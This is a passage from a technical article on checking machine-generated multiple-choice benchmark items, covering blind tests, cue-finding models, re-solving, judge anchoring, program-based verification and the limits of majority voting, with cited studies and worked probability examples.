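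EgoSchema and Neptune test whether a model can choose the correct option without the image or video, but neither of the last two gates does this. The text-only gate leaves the options out, and the distractor gate only assesses whether they are plausible. A question could therefore pass both gates even if its correct option is much longer than its three plausible distractors. A blind multiple-choice test would close this gap with little extra effort.

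The pipeline rewrites a group that fails instead of discarding it. If the problem is in the options, it writes new ones for the affected questions and reruns the checks. If the group still fails, or if a question itself has to change, it extracts visual facts from the frames again and writes all three questions from scratch. It takes new frames when the verifier indicates that more evidence is needed. In total, 10,818 groups passed automatically, and people reviewed and revised the other 23.

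A pass rate of 99.8% after rewriting is weak evidence of quality, because a faulty group gets several chances to pass. Suppose a scene is so predictable that every question about it can be answered without seeing it, and the gate misses 30% of such questions. The chance that at least one attempt passes is 30% with one attempt, 66% with three, and 88% with six. Islam and Song, who also return rejected questions to the generator, allow at most six attempts per phase to control costs and to avoid fitting the questions too closely to the automatic checkers.

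### What a blind test misses

A blind test is less likely to remove a question if its answer key is wrong, as the first section showed, and the guessing calculation can be used to estimate the size of this effect. Suppose a blind solver guesses the true answer to a four-option question 60% of the time. If the key is right, the rule of two removes the question 65% of the time. If the key instead names one of the other three options, and the solver's remaining guesses fall evenly among them, each guess matches the key only 13% of the time and the rule removes the question 5% of the time.

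Blind tests also miss many other faults. Raters discarded about two thirds of Neptune's automatically generated questions, and in GameplayQA human checkers flagged 8% of a sample as faulty. In EgoSchema, the first round of human review kept only 20–25% of the questions that had passed the automatic filters. Some of the rejected questions had wrong answer keys or distractors that were also correct, while others needed less than 30 seconds of video, too little for a benchmark on long videos.

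The order of the steps matters too, because options written or edited after the blind test can contain new cues. InstructionBench, for example, ran its blind test before GPT-4 had written any distractors. Nagrani and colleagues noticed that their raters' corrections had made a small number of questions answerable without the video again, so they repeated the blind filter at the end. Video-MME-v2 repeats its text-only test with Gemini 3 Pro on every modified question.

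A blind test's result also applies only to the models tested. Neptune was filtered with Gemini 1.0 Pro, yet that model's successor still scored 52% blind. Larger models can answer more questions from memory. Brown and colleagues tested three sizes of the vision-language model LLaVA-OneVision without images or video. Scores rose with model size on MMMU, which requires a lot of subject knowledge, but stayed flat on VSI-Bench, which asks about sizes, positions and counts in videos of indoor scenes. A knowledge-heavy benchmark therefore needs a new blind test when stronger models appear.

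Finally, a question may need visual input without needing the whole video or the order of its frames. In GameplayQA, GPT-5 mini scored 41.7% from a single random frame, about 12 percentage points more than with no video. With all the frames in random order, it scored 54.8%, about 8 points below its normal result. A benchmark meant to test the order of events needs these comparisons as well as a blind test.

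### Training a text-only model to find the cues

A blind test measures what a model can already guess. It can miss patterns that run through a whole benchmark, because the solver sees only one question at a time. In VSI-Bench, more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench, an image benchmark, 64 of the questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera involve books, and the books are closer in 60 of them. A model trained on similar questions can exploit these patterns without the image or video.

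Brown and colleagues look for such patterns by training a text-only model on the benchmark itself. They split the questions at random into five parts, train Qwen2-7B on the questions, options and answers in four of them, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this with each part held out in turn, so that every question is answered by a model that did not train on it. The score is the average probability the model assigns to the right option or, for numerical questions, the average closeness of its answer to the right number. The same model's score before training measures how well it could already answer the questions, and the increase after training measures what it learned from the other questions.

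| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two benchmarks with large gains take their questions from templates. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, so the MMMU result does not mean that its questions need them. The model seems to have used knowledge from its training, which an ordinary blind test can detect.

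MMStar was built by removing questions that language models could answer blind, then reviewing the rest by hand. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 24.2% on MMStar and 25.5% on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, so they would look equally sound in a blind test alone. After training, it gained 5.4 points on MMStar but 13.6 on that part of VSI-Bench.

These cues can distort comparisons even if no developer trains on the test questions. Brown and colleagues trained a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 separate questions made with the VSI-Bench templates. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them. Most of the gain could therefore have come from learning the answer patterns rather than from better spatial understanding.

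The training also gives each question a score, which benchmark makers can use to decide what to rewrite or remove. In a trial on VSI-Bench, Brown and colleagues instead wrote filters by hand, based on answer statistics such as how close an object's size is to the average for its type. The filters removed 54% of the questions, and the trained video model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the videos and from 57.1 to 48.7 with them. The advantage from seeing the videos grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4. An automatic version, which repeatedly removed the most predictable questions of each type and rescored the rest, raised the advantage to between 14.1 and 14.7 points.

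Filtering skewed the mix of questions. The hand-written filters removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones, so Brown and colleagues released the smaller set as a separate benchmark rather than as a replacement for VSI-Bench.

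## Verifying the answer by solving the question again

Blind tests tend to keep questions with wrong answer keys. The usual way to find these errors is to have a solver answer each question from its source and compare its answer with the key.

Comparing model answers with the key can also find errors in human-written questions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares language models on 73 multiple-choice statistics questions from existing exams. Before scoring the models, the team flagged each question on which at most one model's answer matched the key, and checked it against the original exam materials. Two of the 25 questions from a high-school exam had wrong keys, one of which listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. The other flagged questions were hard, or depended on an image or an earlier question that the models did not have, so a person still has to check each mismatch.

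A match is also less informative than it looks, because the solver may have repeated the generator's mistake. This is more likely when the two have more in common.

### Degrees of independence

The simplest useful check is to have the same model answer the question in a new session, without seeing the answer key or the reasoning behind it. This can catch slips that the model is unlikely to repeat, such as a miscount or a mistyped option letter, but not a factual error that it repeats in every session.

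A model from a different family, trained by another company, may not make the same factual error as the model that wrote the question. But if the error comes from a caption that says "olive oil" when the video shows butter, the second model will probably repeat it unless it is given the video frames. The checker can also use a different method, such as counting the entries in a list with a program instead of having a model read the list.

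These changes cannot be strictly ranked. The same model, when given the frames, may catch an error that five other models miss because they were all given the caption.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared some of these changes on code, tutorials and presentation scripts rather than benchmark items. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 documents, each with five planted errors. Moving the review to a new session raised F1, a score that falls with both missed errors and false alarms, from 27.1% to 28.6%, which was not a significant difference. Two reviews by the original model in new sessions together found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one such review and one by a different model found 56.7%.

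That gain may come from GPT-5.4 being better at finding errors, rather than from the difference between the models. Two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, did about as well as the mixed pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from another company, did no better than the original model, so using a different model family did not make up for a weak solver.

### Solving compared with judging

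The answer key gives a strong hint to a judge asked to check it, even though checking one answer looks easier than solving the question. For example, a judge that has read the key "olive oil" may take the shiny pan as a reason to agree.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) measures this effect with category labels instead of answer keys. When the earlier label was wrong, the judge corrected it 21.6% of the time without seeing the label and 11.3% of the time when it saw the label. In another 219 cases, adding a wrong label lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. The prompts with labels also contained other new details, so the label may not explain the whole drop. Step-by-step reasoning did not remove the effect, but a warning in the prompt reduced the estimated accuracy loss to zero.

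Newer models also rely on the reference solution they are given. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and three other models mark 1,151 physics answers written by GPT-3.5. The models marked with no reference solution, with the official one, or with a deliberately false one. The official solution made the marks more accurate and the false one made them less accurate, which should not happen if a model checks the physics for itself. Even with false solutions, the models ranked the answers in much the same order as human markers did.

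In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested judges that check the values an AI agent passes to its software tools, such as a rental car's ID. In one experiment, they hid the text that showed the correct value but left a wrong value visible. They measured AUROC, the chance that a judge scores a random correct value above a random wrong one, where 50% is guessing. Hiding the text lowered the four judges' AUROC from 92–99.9% to 40–49%. Without the evidence, the judges tended to prefer the wrong value they could see rather than become unsure.

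In another test, Ma and colleagues paired each of 59 wrong values with snippets from the agent's history that contained it. Three of the four judges then each accepted between 28 and 49 of the values, and the largest judge accepted two. Grounding checks could lead to the same error when they show the judge a passage selected because it contains the keyed answer. The passage may mention olive oil without saying that the cook used it.

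They address this by having a separate model read the full history, without seeing the proposed value, and write down what the value should be and why. The judge then compares that answer with the proposed value. On the test with hidden text, this raised AUROC to between 98% and 99.6%. Much of that gain came from restoring the missing text, since three of the judges did equally well when they received the full history themselves. But judges also rejected many correct default values they could already see, and accepted far more of them once the separate model had explained why the default applied.

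*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found the opposite failure. It replaced the reference answers that judges were supposed to mark by, and the judges often ignored the replacements and relied on their own knowledge. The problem almost disappeared when the replacement matched the judge's own answer. Together, these results suggest that a judge follows the reference answer unless it has a confident answer of its own. If so, judges will miss wrong reference answers most often on difficult or unfamiliar questions, where generators are also more likely to make mistakes.

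A judge's written explanation does not prove that it checked the answer key. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) showed judges pairs of summaries with true, false or meaningless labels about where the summaries came from. Both the verdicts and the explanations shifted towards the labels. The shift was much smaller when judges first had to write notes citing the source text, then score the summaries from those notes, which they could not change.

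Solving can also fail on multiple-choice questions, because a model may choose an option even when none is correct. *BSBench* (2025) replaced the correct option in a set of graduate-level science questions with "This is a sample answer", and most models chose one of the remaining wrong options. Claude 3.7 once wrote that an option was "closest, but still not accurate", and chose it anyway. If a generator writes four wrong options and marks the closest one as correct, a solver may well confirm it. Asking for an answer before showing the options would avoid this.

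### BenchMaker: three checks by one model

In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) combine judging and solving in a tool called BenchMaker. It turns a short description of a subject into multiple-choice items, each with a worked solution for the correct answer. GPT-4o mini writes the items and does all the checking.

In the first check, the generator examines the question, the answer and the distractors as it writes each one, and starts again if it finds a fault. Yuan and colleagues also tried a single review of the finished item, but this helped only slightly in mathematics and hardly at all on general knowledge.

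Next, the model answers the question several times, and BenchMaker takes the most common answer. BenchMaker keeps the key if it matches this answer. Otherwise, the model compares the rationales for the two answers and picks the one it judges correct. The prompt labels them only "Candidate 1" and "Candidate 2", without indicating which one supports the original key. The chosen rationale's answer becomes the final key, so this step can repair an item as well as reject it. The model can also report that no option, or more than one, is correct.

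The correct answer to one of BenchMaker's items is the smallest positive integer that is divisible by 6, 10 and 15 and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4. The options are 120, 20, 90 and 30, and the key is 30. If the generator had marked 90 as correct, a judge reading its rationale could confirm each division and overlook the word "smallest", the only condition 90 fails. A solver that works upwards from the lowest common multiple would get 30 immediately, and comparing the two solutions would show that the rationale for 90 had left out that condition.

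To measure the effect of each check, Yuan and colleagues had Qwen-Plus, a model from another company, rate "faithfulness", meaning that an item is clear and its key correct. They first tested this judge on MATH, a set of human-written competition problems that they assumed to be free of faults. Harder problems were longer, and the judge wrote longer analyses of them and gave them lower scores. Once they controlled for the length of the analysis, neither the difficulty nor the length of a problem had a significant effect. They therefore fitted this model to the average score of each generator:

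judge's score = generator's adjusted score + c × length of judgment + error

Here c is the estimated effect of length. They set the adjusted score of the human-written problems to 1, so a score slightly above 1 does not mean a generated set has fewer errors than MATH. The adjustment may also hide some real faults. A judge that finds an error may write more to explain it, and the formula would then treat part of the lower score as a length effect.

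The table shows the results for MATH-style items as Yuan and colleagues added components one at a time. The third column gives the average error rate of a group of tested models on the hardest items.

| Version | Faithfulness | Error rate on hardest items | Minutes per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 0.665 | 63.5% | 0.17 |
| With measures to vary the items | 0.623 | 62.8% | 0.20 |
| With checks at each step | 0.924 | 55.7% | 0.23 |
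| With repeated answers and comparison | 1.019 | 51.5% | 0.35 |
| Final version, with harder items | 0.930 | 76.8% | 0.42 |

The largest gain, from 0.623 to 0.924, came from the least independent check, in which the generator reviews its own work as it writes. Many of GPT-4o mini's faults were apparently slips that the model could catch on a second look. Part of the gain may also come from solving the problem, because BenchMaker's prompt has the generator work out a solution before writing the options, while the simple prompt goes straight from the question to the options. Repeated answering and comparison added another 0.095, and might have added more if the earlier check had not already removed many of the same faults.

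BenchMaker also uses the repeated answers to estimate difficulty. An item's difficulty score is the share of the model's answers that differ from the key:

difficulty score = answers that differ from the key / all answers

On items modelled on MMLU-Pro, this score had a rank correlation of 0.415 with the tested models' error rates. The correlation was 0.089 for GPT-4o mini's direct ratings of each item's difficulty and 0.021 for the target difficulty it had been given.

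To produce harder items, BenchMaker shows the generator existing items with high difficulty scores and asks for harder ones. An item with a wrong answer key also gets a high score if it passes the earlier checks, so faulty items can end up among these examples. This may be one reason faithfulness fell to 0.930 in the final version, although the generator also has more chances to make a mistake when writing harder items.

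Yuan and colleagues then checked 80 random items by hand and found six faulty ones (7.5%). Three had wrong keys and three had no correct option. The judge flagged five items, but only three of them were among the six, so it missed half of the faulty items. With so few cases, the true share missed could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Removing the five flagged items would have left three faulty ones among 75, or 4%. The judge's instruction to "Avoid attempting to solve the problem yourself" may have contributed to the misses.

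Solving a question again does not catch faults that leave the answer unchanged. One of BenchMaker's published examples, about the balconies of an apartment building, refers to an "accompanying diagram" that does not exist. It gives a formula for the area of each balcony, which comes to 14 square metres, and asks for the probability that a randomly chosen balcony is larger than 8 square metres. The answer key says 1.0. Any competent solver will get the same answer, even though the diagram is missing and every balcony is the same size.

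### Checking with tools and programs

A program computes its answer from the data and gives the same result each time it runs on them. The answer can still be wrong if the data are wrong or if the program was written for a different question from the one in the item.

*MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses tools to check questions about images. It updates MMBench, a multiple-choice test for models that read images, with new pictures from the web. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash write each question with an answer and a plan for finding it. Specialized tools then carry out the plan by locating objects, estimating depth, naming colours or reading text. Qwen3 receives the question and the tools' written results, but not the image, and works out an answer. The question stays only if this answer matches the original one.

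Qwen3 has to rely on the tools' output instead of the image, to keep perception separate from reasoning. A verifier with access to the image might hallucinate the same nonexistent object as the generator. When Liu and colleagues checked samples of the finished items by hand, 96.06% of the answers were correct. They do not say how many items the verifier rejected or how accurate the answers were beforehand, so the figure does not show how much the check contributed.

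The tools are mostly vision models and can misread a colour or miss an object. A wrong reading confirms a wrong answer key if the generator made the same mistake; otherwise, it may cause a sound question to fail. The generator's plan also determines which parts of the image the tools examine, so anything the generator overlooked may be missing from the evidence.

A model can draw a wrong conclusion even from correct tool readings. One item shows about 20 toy cars in a rotated grid whose rows run diagonally across the picture. The tools correctly reported an orange car above and to the right of a yellow one. Qwen3 concluded that the two cars stood "in the same diagonal row", which matched the answer key. Liu and colleagues count this as an error because, relative to the grid, the cars are in a row and not on a diagonal. The wording is partly at fault, since "diagonal row" could also describe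 a row that looks diagonal in the picture.

*Scaling Spatial Reasoning in MLLMs through Programmatic Data Synthesis* (Zhi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses programs to produce the answers to its questions, which are training data rather than benchmark items. Most of the scenes come from simulators, which record the exact position and size of every object. GPT-4o writes a question, such as which of three objects is tallest, and Qwen3-32B writes three programs, each from a different prompt, to answer it from the recorded data. The pipeline drops the question if the results disagree.

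This catches ordinary programming errors, such as sorting a list in the wrong direction, but not a misreading that all three programs share. Suppose the question is how far a sofa is from a table, and the data give the centre of each object. The sofa is 2 metres long, the table is 1 metre long, and they stand end to end with their centres 2.5 metres apart. All three programs may well return 2.5 metres, although the gap between the sofa and the table is only 1 metre.

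Some questions also need a final step that no program checks. In one example, programs establish that a column is the tallest of three objects and that it is closer to a blanket than an armchair is. A language model combines these facts into a question about whether a pet could easily reach the tallest object from the blanket, and answers that the column is the most accessible. Both facts may be right, but neither shows that a pet can easily reach a column. Another language model reviews such answers for logical consistency, so this check has the same weaknesses as other judging by models.

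A simpler use of programs is to recompute numerical answers. Verma, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) generated 200 long reports with charts for *SynthDocBench* and kept a hidden record of the data behind each chart. When the answer to a question is a single number, a program recalculates it from this record. If the result differs from the answer key by more than 5%, the team corrects or drops the question. This check removed fewer than 2% of the chart-reading questions.

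The tolerance allows for rounding, but it also lets small errors through. If the correct count is 40, an answer key of 42 passes. A chart that does not display its data properly also passes, because the program reads the data from the record, not from the page. The program also cannot check whether the question makes clear which number to give.

Only that last problem remained. Two team members reviewed 100 questions and rejected four, each for referring to something the document did not clearly identify. If the rate is the same among the unreviewed questions, nearly 70 of them have this fault.

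### One item through both kinds of check

The cooking video shows how an ambiguous question can pass re-solving and execution. Suppose a generator asks, "How many times did the cook add something to the pan?" It works from a list of steps with timestamps:

- 0:20, chops onion
- 1:10, adds butter
- 1:30, adds onion
- 4:00, adds rice
- 4:00, adds stock

The generator counts the lines and gives "five" as the key. In a new session, a solver reads the same list and answers "four" every time. Comparing the two rationales shows that the generator counted chopping the onion as an addition, so the key changes to "four". Three programs then count the entries that begin with "adds", and each returns 4. The corrected item passes both checks.

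However, the cook pours in the rice and stock together. Someone watching the video could reasonably count three additions, because the question does not say whether to count ingredients or actions. The solver and the programs all counted ingredients because the list gives each ingredient its own line. A solver from another model family would probably do the same if it read that list.

A solver that watched the video might answer "three" and reveal the problem. But comparing the two rationales would only select one of two defensible answers, and the benchmark would penalize models that gave the other. The item needs a new question, such as "How many ingredients did the cook add to the pan?"

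## Majority votes over repeated answers

A single solver answer may contain a random error, so BenchMaker compares the most common of several answers with the answer key. Voting reduces random errors, but it can't correct a mistake that a model makes most of the time. The harm from such a mistake depends on whether the vote tests an existing key or supplies a new one.

### Testing a key and supplying one

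An agreement filter starts with the generator's answer key and keeps an item only if enough solver answers match it. Other pipelines start without a key and adopt the most common answer as the key. This voted label has no outside source of truth to support it. BenchMaker falls between the two because it starts with a key but can replace it when the vote contradicts it.

If a solver's most common answer is wrong on 10% of questions, using it as the key makes 10% of the keys wrong. Suppose instead that a generator writes the keys and gets 5% of them wrong, and the vote is used only to check them. A wrong key then passes only if the solver's most common answer is the same wrong option. If the generator and the solver err independently, and their errors are spread evenly over three wrong options, about 0.2% of the keys that pass are wrong. The figure is 2.8% if the solver's most common answer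 matches half of the generator's wrong keys and is correct on the other half of those questions.

Pipelines also differ in how much agreement they require. Suppose a pipeline asks a solver ten times which fat the cook used, and the solver answers "butter" four times, "olive oil" three times, "lard" twice and "margarine" once.

| Rule for keeping the item | Key is "butter" | Key is "olive oil" |
|---|---|---|
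| Plurality: the key is the most common answer | Keep | Remove |
| Threshold: at least half of the answers match the key | Remove | Remove |
| Unanimity: every answer matches the key | Remove | Remove |
| At least one answer matches the key | Keep | Keep |

The last rule also requires a kind of unanimity, since it removes an item only when every answer disagrees with the key. InstructionBench and the medical training corpus both used this rule.

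### Two rules in use

NVIDIA's *Easiness and Hallucination Filtering*, part of the documentation for a tool that generates multiple-choice benchmarks, describes a filter with two thresholds. Both apply to the same kind of score:

matching share = models whose answer matches the generated key / models asked

The tool computes this share twice, with separate prompts and lists of models. It marks an item as a "hallucination" if one share is below a threshold (0.5 in the sample configuration), and as "easy" if the other is above a second threshold (0.8).

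Each list in the sample configuration has only one model, gpt-oss-120b, so each share can only be 0 or 1. An item is a "hallucination" if the model's answer doesn't match the key and "easy" if it does. Unless the two prompts produce different answers, every item gets one of the two labels. The sample configuration removes neither group, but the documentation also shows settings that remove both, which would delete almost the whole benchmark if each list had only one model. By default, the tool removes "hallucinations" and keeps "easy" items.

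The next table shows how the labels change with the number of models, assuming that both lists produce the same number of matches.

| Models in each list | Matches for "hallucination" | Matches for neither label | Matches for "easy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none possible | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 or 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 to 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 |

With a threshold of 0.5, one match is enough to avoid the "hallucination" label when there are two models, but not when there are three, so NVIDIA advises users to revisit the thresholds whenever they add or remove a model. It also recommends a filter model from another family if the generator would otherwise check its own items, and says that items with too little agreement typically need human review.

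Majority votes can also combine the verdicts of several judge models. *PURE* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether models can tell if two online shop listings show the same product. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote about 3,940 questions. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro itself then judged whether each question had enough evidence, complete options and a single supported answer. A question passed if at least two of the three accepted it, and about 72% passed. Two experts in online retail then checked the remaining 2,819 questions and kept only those they both approved. This review and a final selection by task left 1,457 questions.

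The two-of-three rule may catch fewer faulty items than it appears to, because the generator is also a judge. In the earlier example of three independent judges who each miss 30% of faulty items, about 22% of those items get at least two votes and pass. If Gemini always accepts its own questions, they need only one more vote, and 51% of the faulty ones pass. The actual rate is probably between these figures, and expert review makes the problem much less serious for PURE than for a fully automatic pipeline.

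### When a majority is more reliable than one answer

The case for voting rests on a simple calculation. Take a question with two possible answers, and let p be the chance that a solver gives the right one. The solver answers n times, independently, and n is odd so that there are no ties. The chance that a particular set of k answers is right and the other n − k are wrong is pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. There are C(n, k) ways to choose which k answers are right. The majority is right whenever k is more than half of n, so its chance of being right is

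P(majority right) = sum over all k > n/2 of C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

With five votes and p = 0.6, the chances of exactly three, four and five right answers are 34.6%, 25.9% and 7.8%, which add up to 68%.

| Votes | p = 60% | p = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

More votes make the majority answer more likely to be right when p, the solver's chance of answering a particular question correctly, is above one half, and less likely when p is below one half. Because p can vary between questions, a solver's average accuracy on a benchmark does not determine whether voting helps. For example, a solver could average 60% by having a 90% chance on half of the questions and a 30% chance on the rest. With 25 votes, it would get nearly all of the first half right but only about 2% of the second, so its average would fall to 51%.

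### When the most common answer is wrong

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes if it is the most common. It can also lose to a wrong answer that is only slightly more common. Suppose a solver gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 35% of the time, and spreads the remaining 35% thinly over many others. With 25 answers, and ties settled by a coin toss, the right one wins about 38% of the time. This is slightly better than the 30% for a single answer, because the scattered answers almost never win the vote. As the number of answers grows further, the wrong one wins more reliably. The right one wins about 27% of the time with 100 answers and about 2% with 1,000.

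Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, give a general limit. If the most common answer is wrong and has probability u, the right answer has probability v, and the solver answers b times, then

P(right answer wins) ≤ (1 − (√u − √v)²)ᵇ

The expression in brackets is less than 1, so the limit shrinks exponentially as b grows. For u = 35% and v = 30%, it is still about 15% after 1,000 answers, well above the true chance. For u = 60% and v = 20%, it is below 6% after 25 answers.

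Li and Long also measured how often this happens on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by having GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B answer each problem nine times. A wrong answer got more votes than the right one on 28.4% of the problems for GPT-4.1 mini and 27.2% for Qwen. On 6.6% of the problems, each model gave the right answer at least once but gave a wrong one more often. On the rest of these problems, about a fifth of the whole set, it never gave the right answer in nine attempts, so no voting rule could have chosen it. Both are small, older models, and a limit of 1,024 tokens (word pieces) per solution may have cut some solutions short, so current models should do much better.

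### Majority and consensus filters for wrong labels

Researchers used votes to find wrong labels long before language models wrote benchmarks. In *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, Brodley and Friedl (1999) used five training datasets, including one of satellite measurements labelled by vegetation type. They swapped some labels between classes that people tend to confuse, so they knew which labels they had made wrong. They then divided each dataset into four parts, trained three kinds of classifier on three of the parts, and had them predict the labels in the fourth, repeating this until they had tested every part.

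Their majority filter removes an example if at least two of the three classifiers disagree with its label. Their consensus filter removes it only if all three disagree. If classifiers wrongly reject a good label with probability r, wrongly accept a bad one with probability s, and err independently, then

| | Majority of three | Consensus of three |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of discarding a good label | 3r²(1 − r) + r³ | r³ |
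| Chance of keeping a bad label | 3s²(1 − s) + s³ | 1 − (1 − s)³ |

When r and s are both 20%, the majority filter makes each error about 10% of the time. The consensus filter discards fewer than 1% of the good labels but keeps 49% of the bad ones, more than twice as many as a single classifier would.

The measured results follow the same pattern but are less extreme, presumably because the classifiers often made the same errors. The next table shows the results for a noise level of 20%, which means that each example from the easily confused classes had a 20% chance of having its label swapped.

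| Data | Majority: good labels discarded | Majority: bad labels kept | Consensus: good labels discarded | Consensus: bad labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land cover | 20% | 18% | 7% | 42% |
| Credit approval | 25% | 32% | 7% | 59% |
| Road images | 30% | 28% | 13% | 41% |
| Outdoor scenes | 8% | 18% | 1% | 33% |
| Fire severity | 36% | 21% | 21% | 36% |

In the land-cover data, about 14% of labels were wrong before filtering. The majority filter removed 29% of the examples, and 3.6% of the remaining labels were wrong. The consensus filter removed only 15%, but about 7% of the remaining labels were wrong. Brodley and Friedl recommend majority filters when data are plentiful and consensus filters when they are scarce. By that advice, a benchmark maker whose generator can easily replace discarded items should choose the majority filter or a stricter rule.

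The fire data show that a majority filter can remove most of the unusual examples. Most of the records describe days without a fire, and the classifiers could hardly tell the levels of fire severity apart. Even before any labels had been swapped, the filter removed about 95% of the days with a fire and only 16% of the days without one. Many of the discarded labels may have been correct, because the measurements might not have contained enough information to predict them.

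Two differences make these results only a rough guide to answer keys. The classifiers learned from the same faulty labels they were checking, while a solver does not normally train on the keys. On the other hand, Brodley and Friedl swapped labels at random, so there was no reason for a classifier to make the same mistake on the same example. A generator and a solver may make the same mistake because they share a misconception or a misleading source.

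### How well agreement predicts correctness

Self-consistency is the share of one model's repeated answers that agree with its most common answer. If it reliably indicated correctness, a benchmark maker could accept voted labels with high agreement and send the rest to people. Ding tested whether it does in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), using data from 53 participants in a graduate computer science course. Each participant wrote prompts for two set-ups using models from the GPT-4.1 family and collected 50 answers per question, which produced 265,000 answers. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

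Ding measured the rank correlation between self-consistency and whether the most common answer was right. The correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME and from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA. Most were too weak to justify trusting an answer because of agreement alone. A likely reason for the higher values on AIME is that wrong answers there can scatter over hundreds of numbers, while wrong answers on GPQA are limited to three options. If so, agreement should be more informative when solvers answer before they see the options.

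The table shows what would happen to voted labels on GPQA if a filter accepted only those with at least 80% agreement.

| Model and prompt | Wrong labels before filtering | Labels with at least 80% agreement | Wrong labels among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step-by-step reasoning | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

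For GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, the filter would discard 23% of the labels and lower the error rate only from 52% to 48%. GPT-4.1 repeated its answers more often than GPT-4.1 mini but was no more accurate, so its high agreement was weak evidence that a label was correct. The filter worked best when the model reasoned step by step, but that result comes from a separate set of runs. In those runs, 39% of the high-agreement labels were wrong when the model did not reason step by step.

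Different prompts did not remove these errors. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 gave a confidently wrong answer for every participant who tested it. Some of the agreement came from the position of the options. Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions and found that the content of GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same in every order for only 56% of them, compared with 35% for GPT-4.1 mini. Pipelines should therefore shuffle the options between votes, as in repeated blind tests.

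These are older models, and none was trained to reason at length before answering. Ding also tested three newer Claude models on 48 GPQA questions, with ten answers per question. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. The same error rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 20%. Opus got only 58% of the questions right overall, surprisingly low for such a recent model, so faulty answer keys or the test set-up may explain part of the result. On one question, GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models chose D while the key was B. The general finding that agreement is a weak sign of correctness is therefore more reliable than any single error rate.

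### Votes that lower accuracy

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compared a single answer with a vote over 64 answers on all 198 GPQA Diamond questions. The vote lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. It still raised average accuracy, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

Voting can raise average accuracy while making the solver worse on most questions, because the gains are larger than the losses. Suppose that on seven of ten questions, the right answer has a 20% chance and some wrong answer is more common. On the other three, the right answer has a 45% chance and is the most common. With enough votes, accuracy falls to 0% on the seven and rises to 100% on the three, so the average goes up from 27.5% to 30%. A benchmark maker who measures only average accuracy would not notice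 that voting has produced a wrong answer key for seven of the ten questions.

An agreement threshold did not meaningfully improve accuracy. Bahuguna took eight answers, accepted the most common one if it had at least 75% of them, and otherwise took a vote over all 64. This saved some computation but left accuracy within 0.2 percentage points of the full vote, and none of the 22 settings tested did meaningfully better. On questions where at least 75% of the full sample agreed, Qwen's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's 28.6%. Llama did slightly better, at 30.4%, on questions where fewer than half of its answers agreed.

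Another idea is to weight each answer by the model's confidence in it. Bahuguna measured how much more probable Qwen's chosen letter was than the next most likely one. Even when an answer disagreed with the majority, the typical odds in favour of its letter were at least 780 million to one. Within a question, the model was no more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. By the time the model writes its letter, its reasoning has apparently settled the choice, so weighting answers by the letter's probability would probably change little.

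Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B are small, old models, and Llama was barely better than guessing. More capable models make fewer mistakes, but many of their mistakes can still be consistent. Bahuguna cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about 90% of a set of financial questions correctly. When the researchers reworded the questions without changing their meaning, 60% of the errors still had a consistency of at least 80%. If nearly all the right answers were also that consistent, keeping only answers with at least 80% consistency would have lowered the error rate from 10% to about 6%.

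### Abstaining when the lead is small

A majority vote does not have to label every question. *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to training data. It improves on a method in which a model answers unlabelled questions many times and then learns to give its most common answer more often. If that answer is wrong, the model makes the same mistake more often in later rounds.

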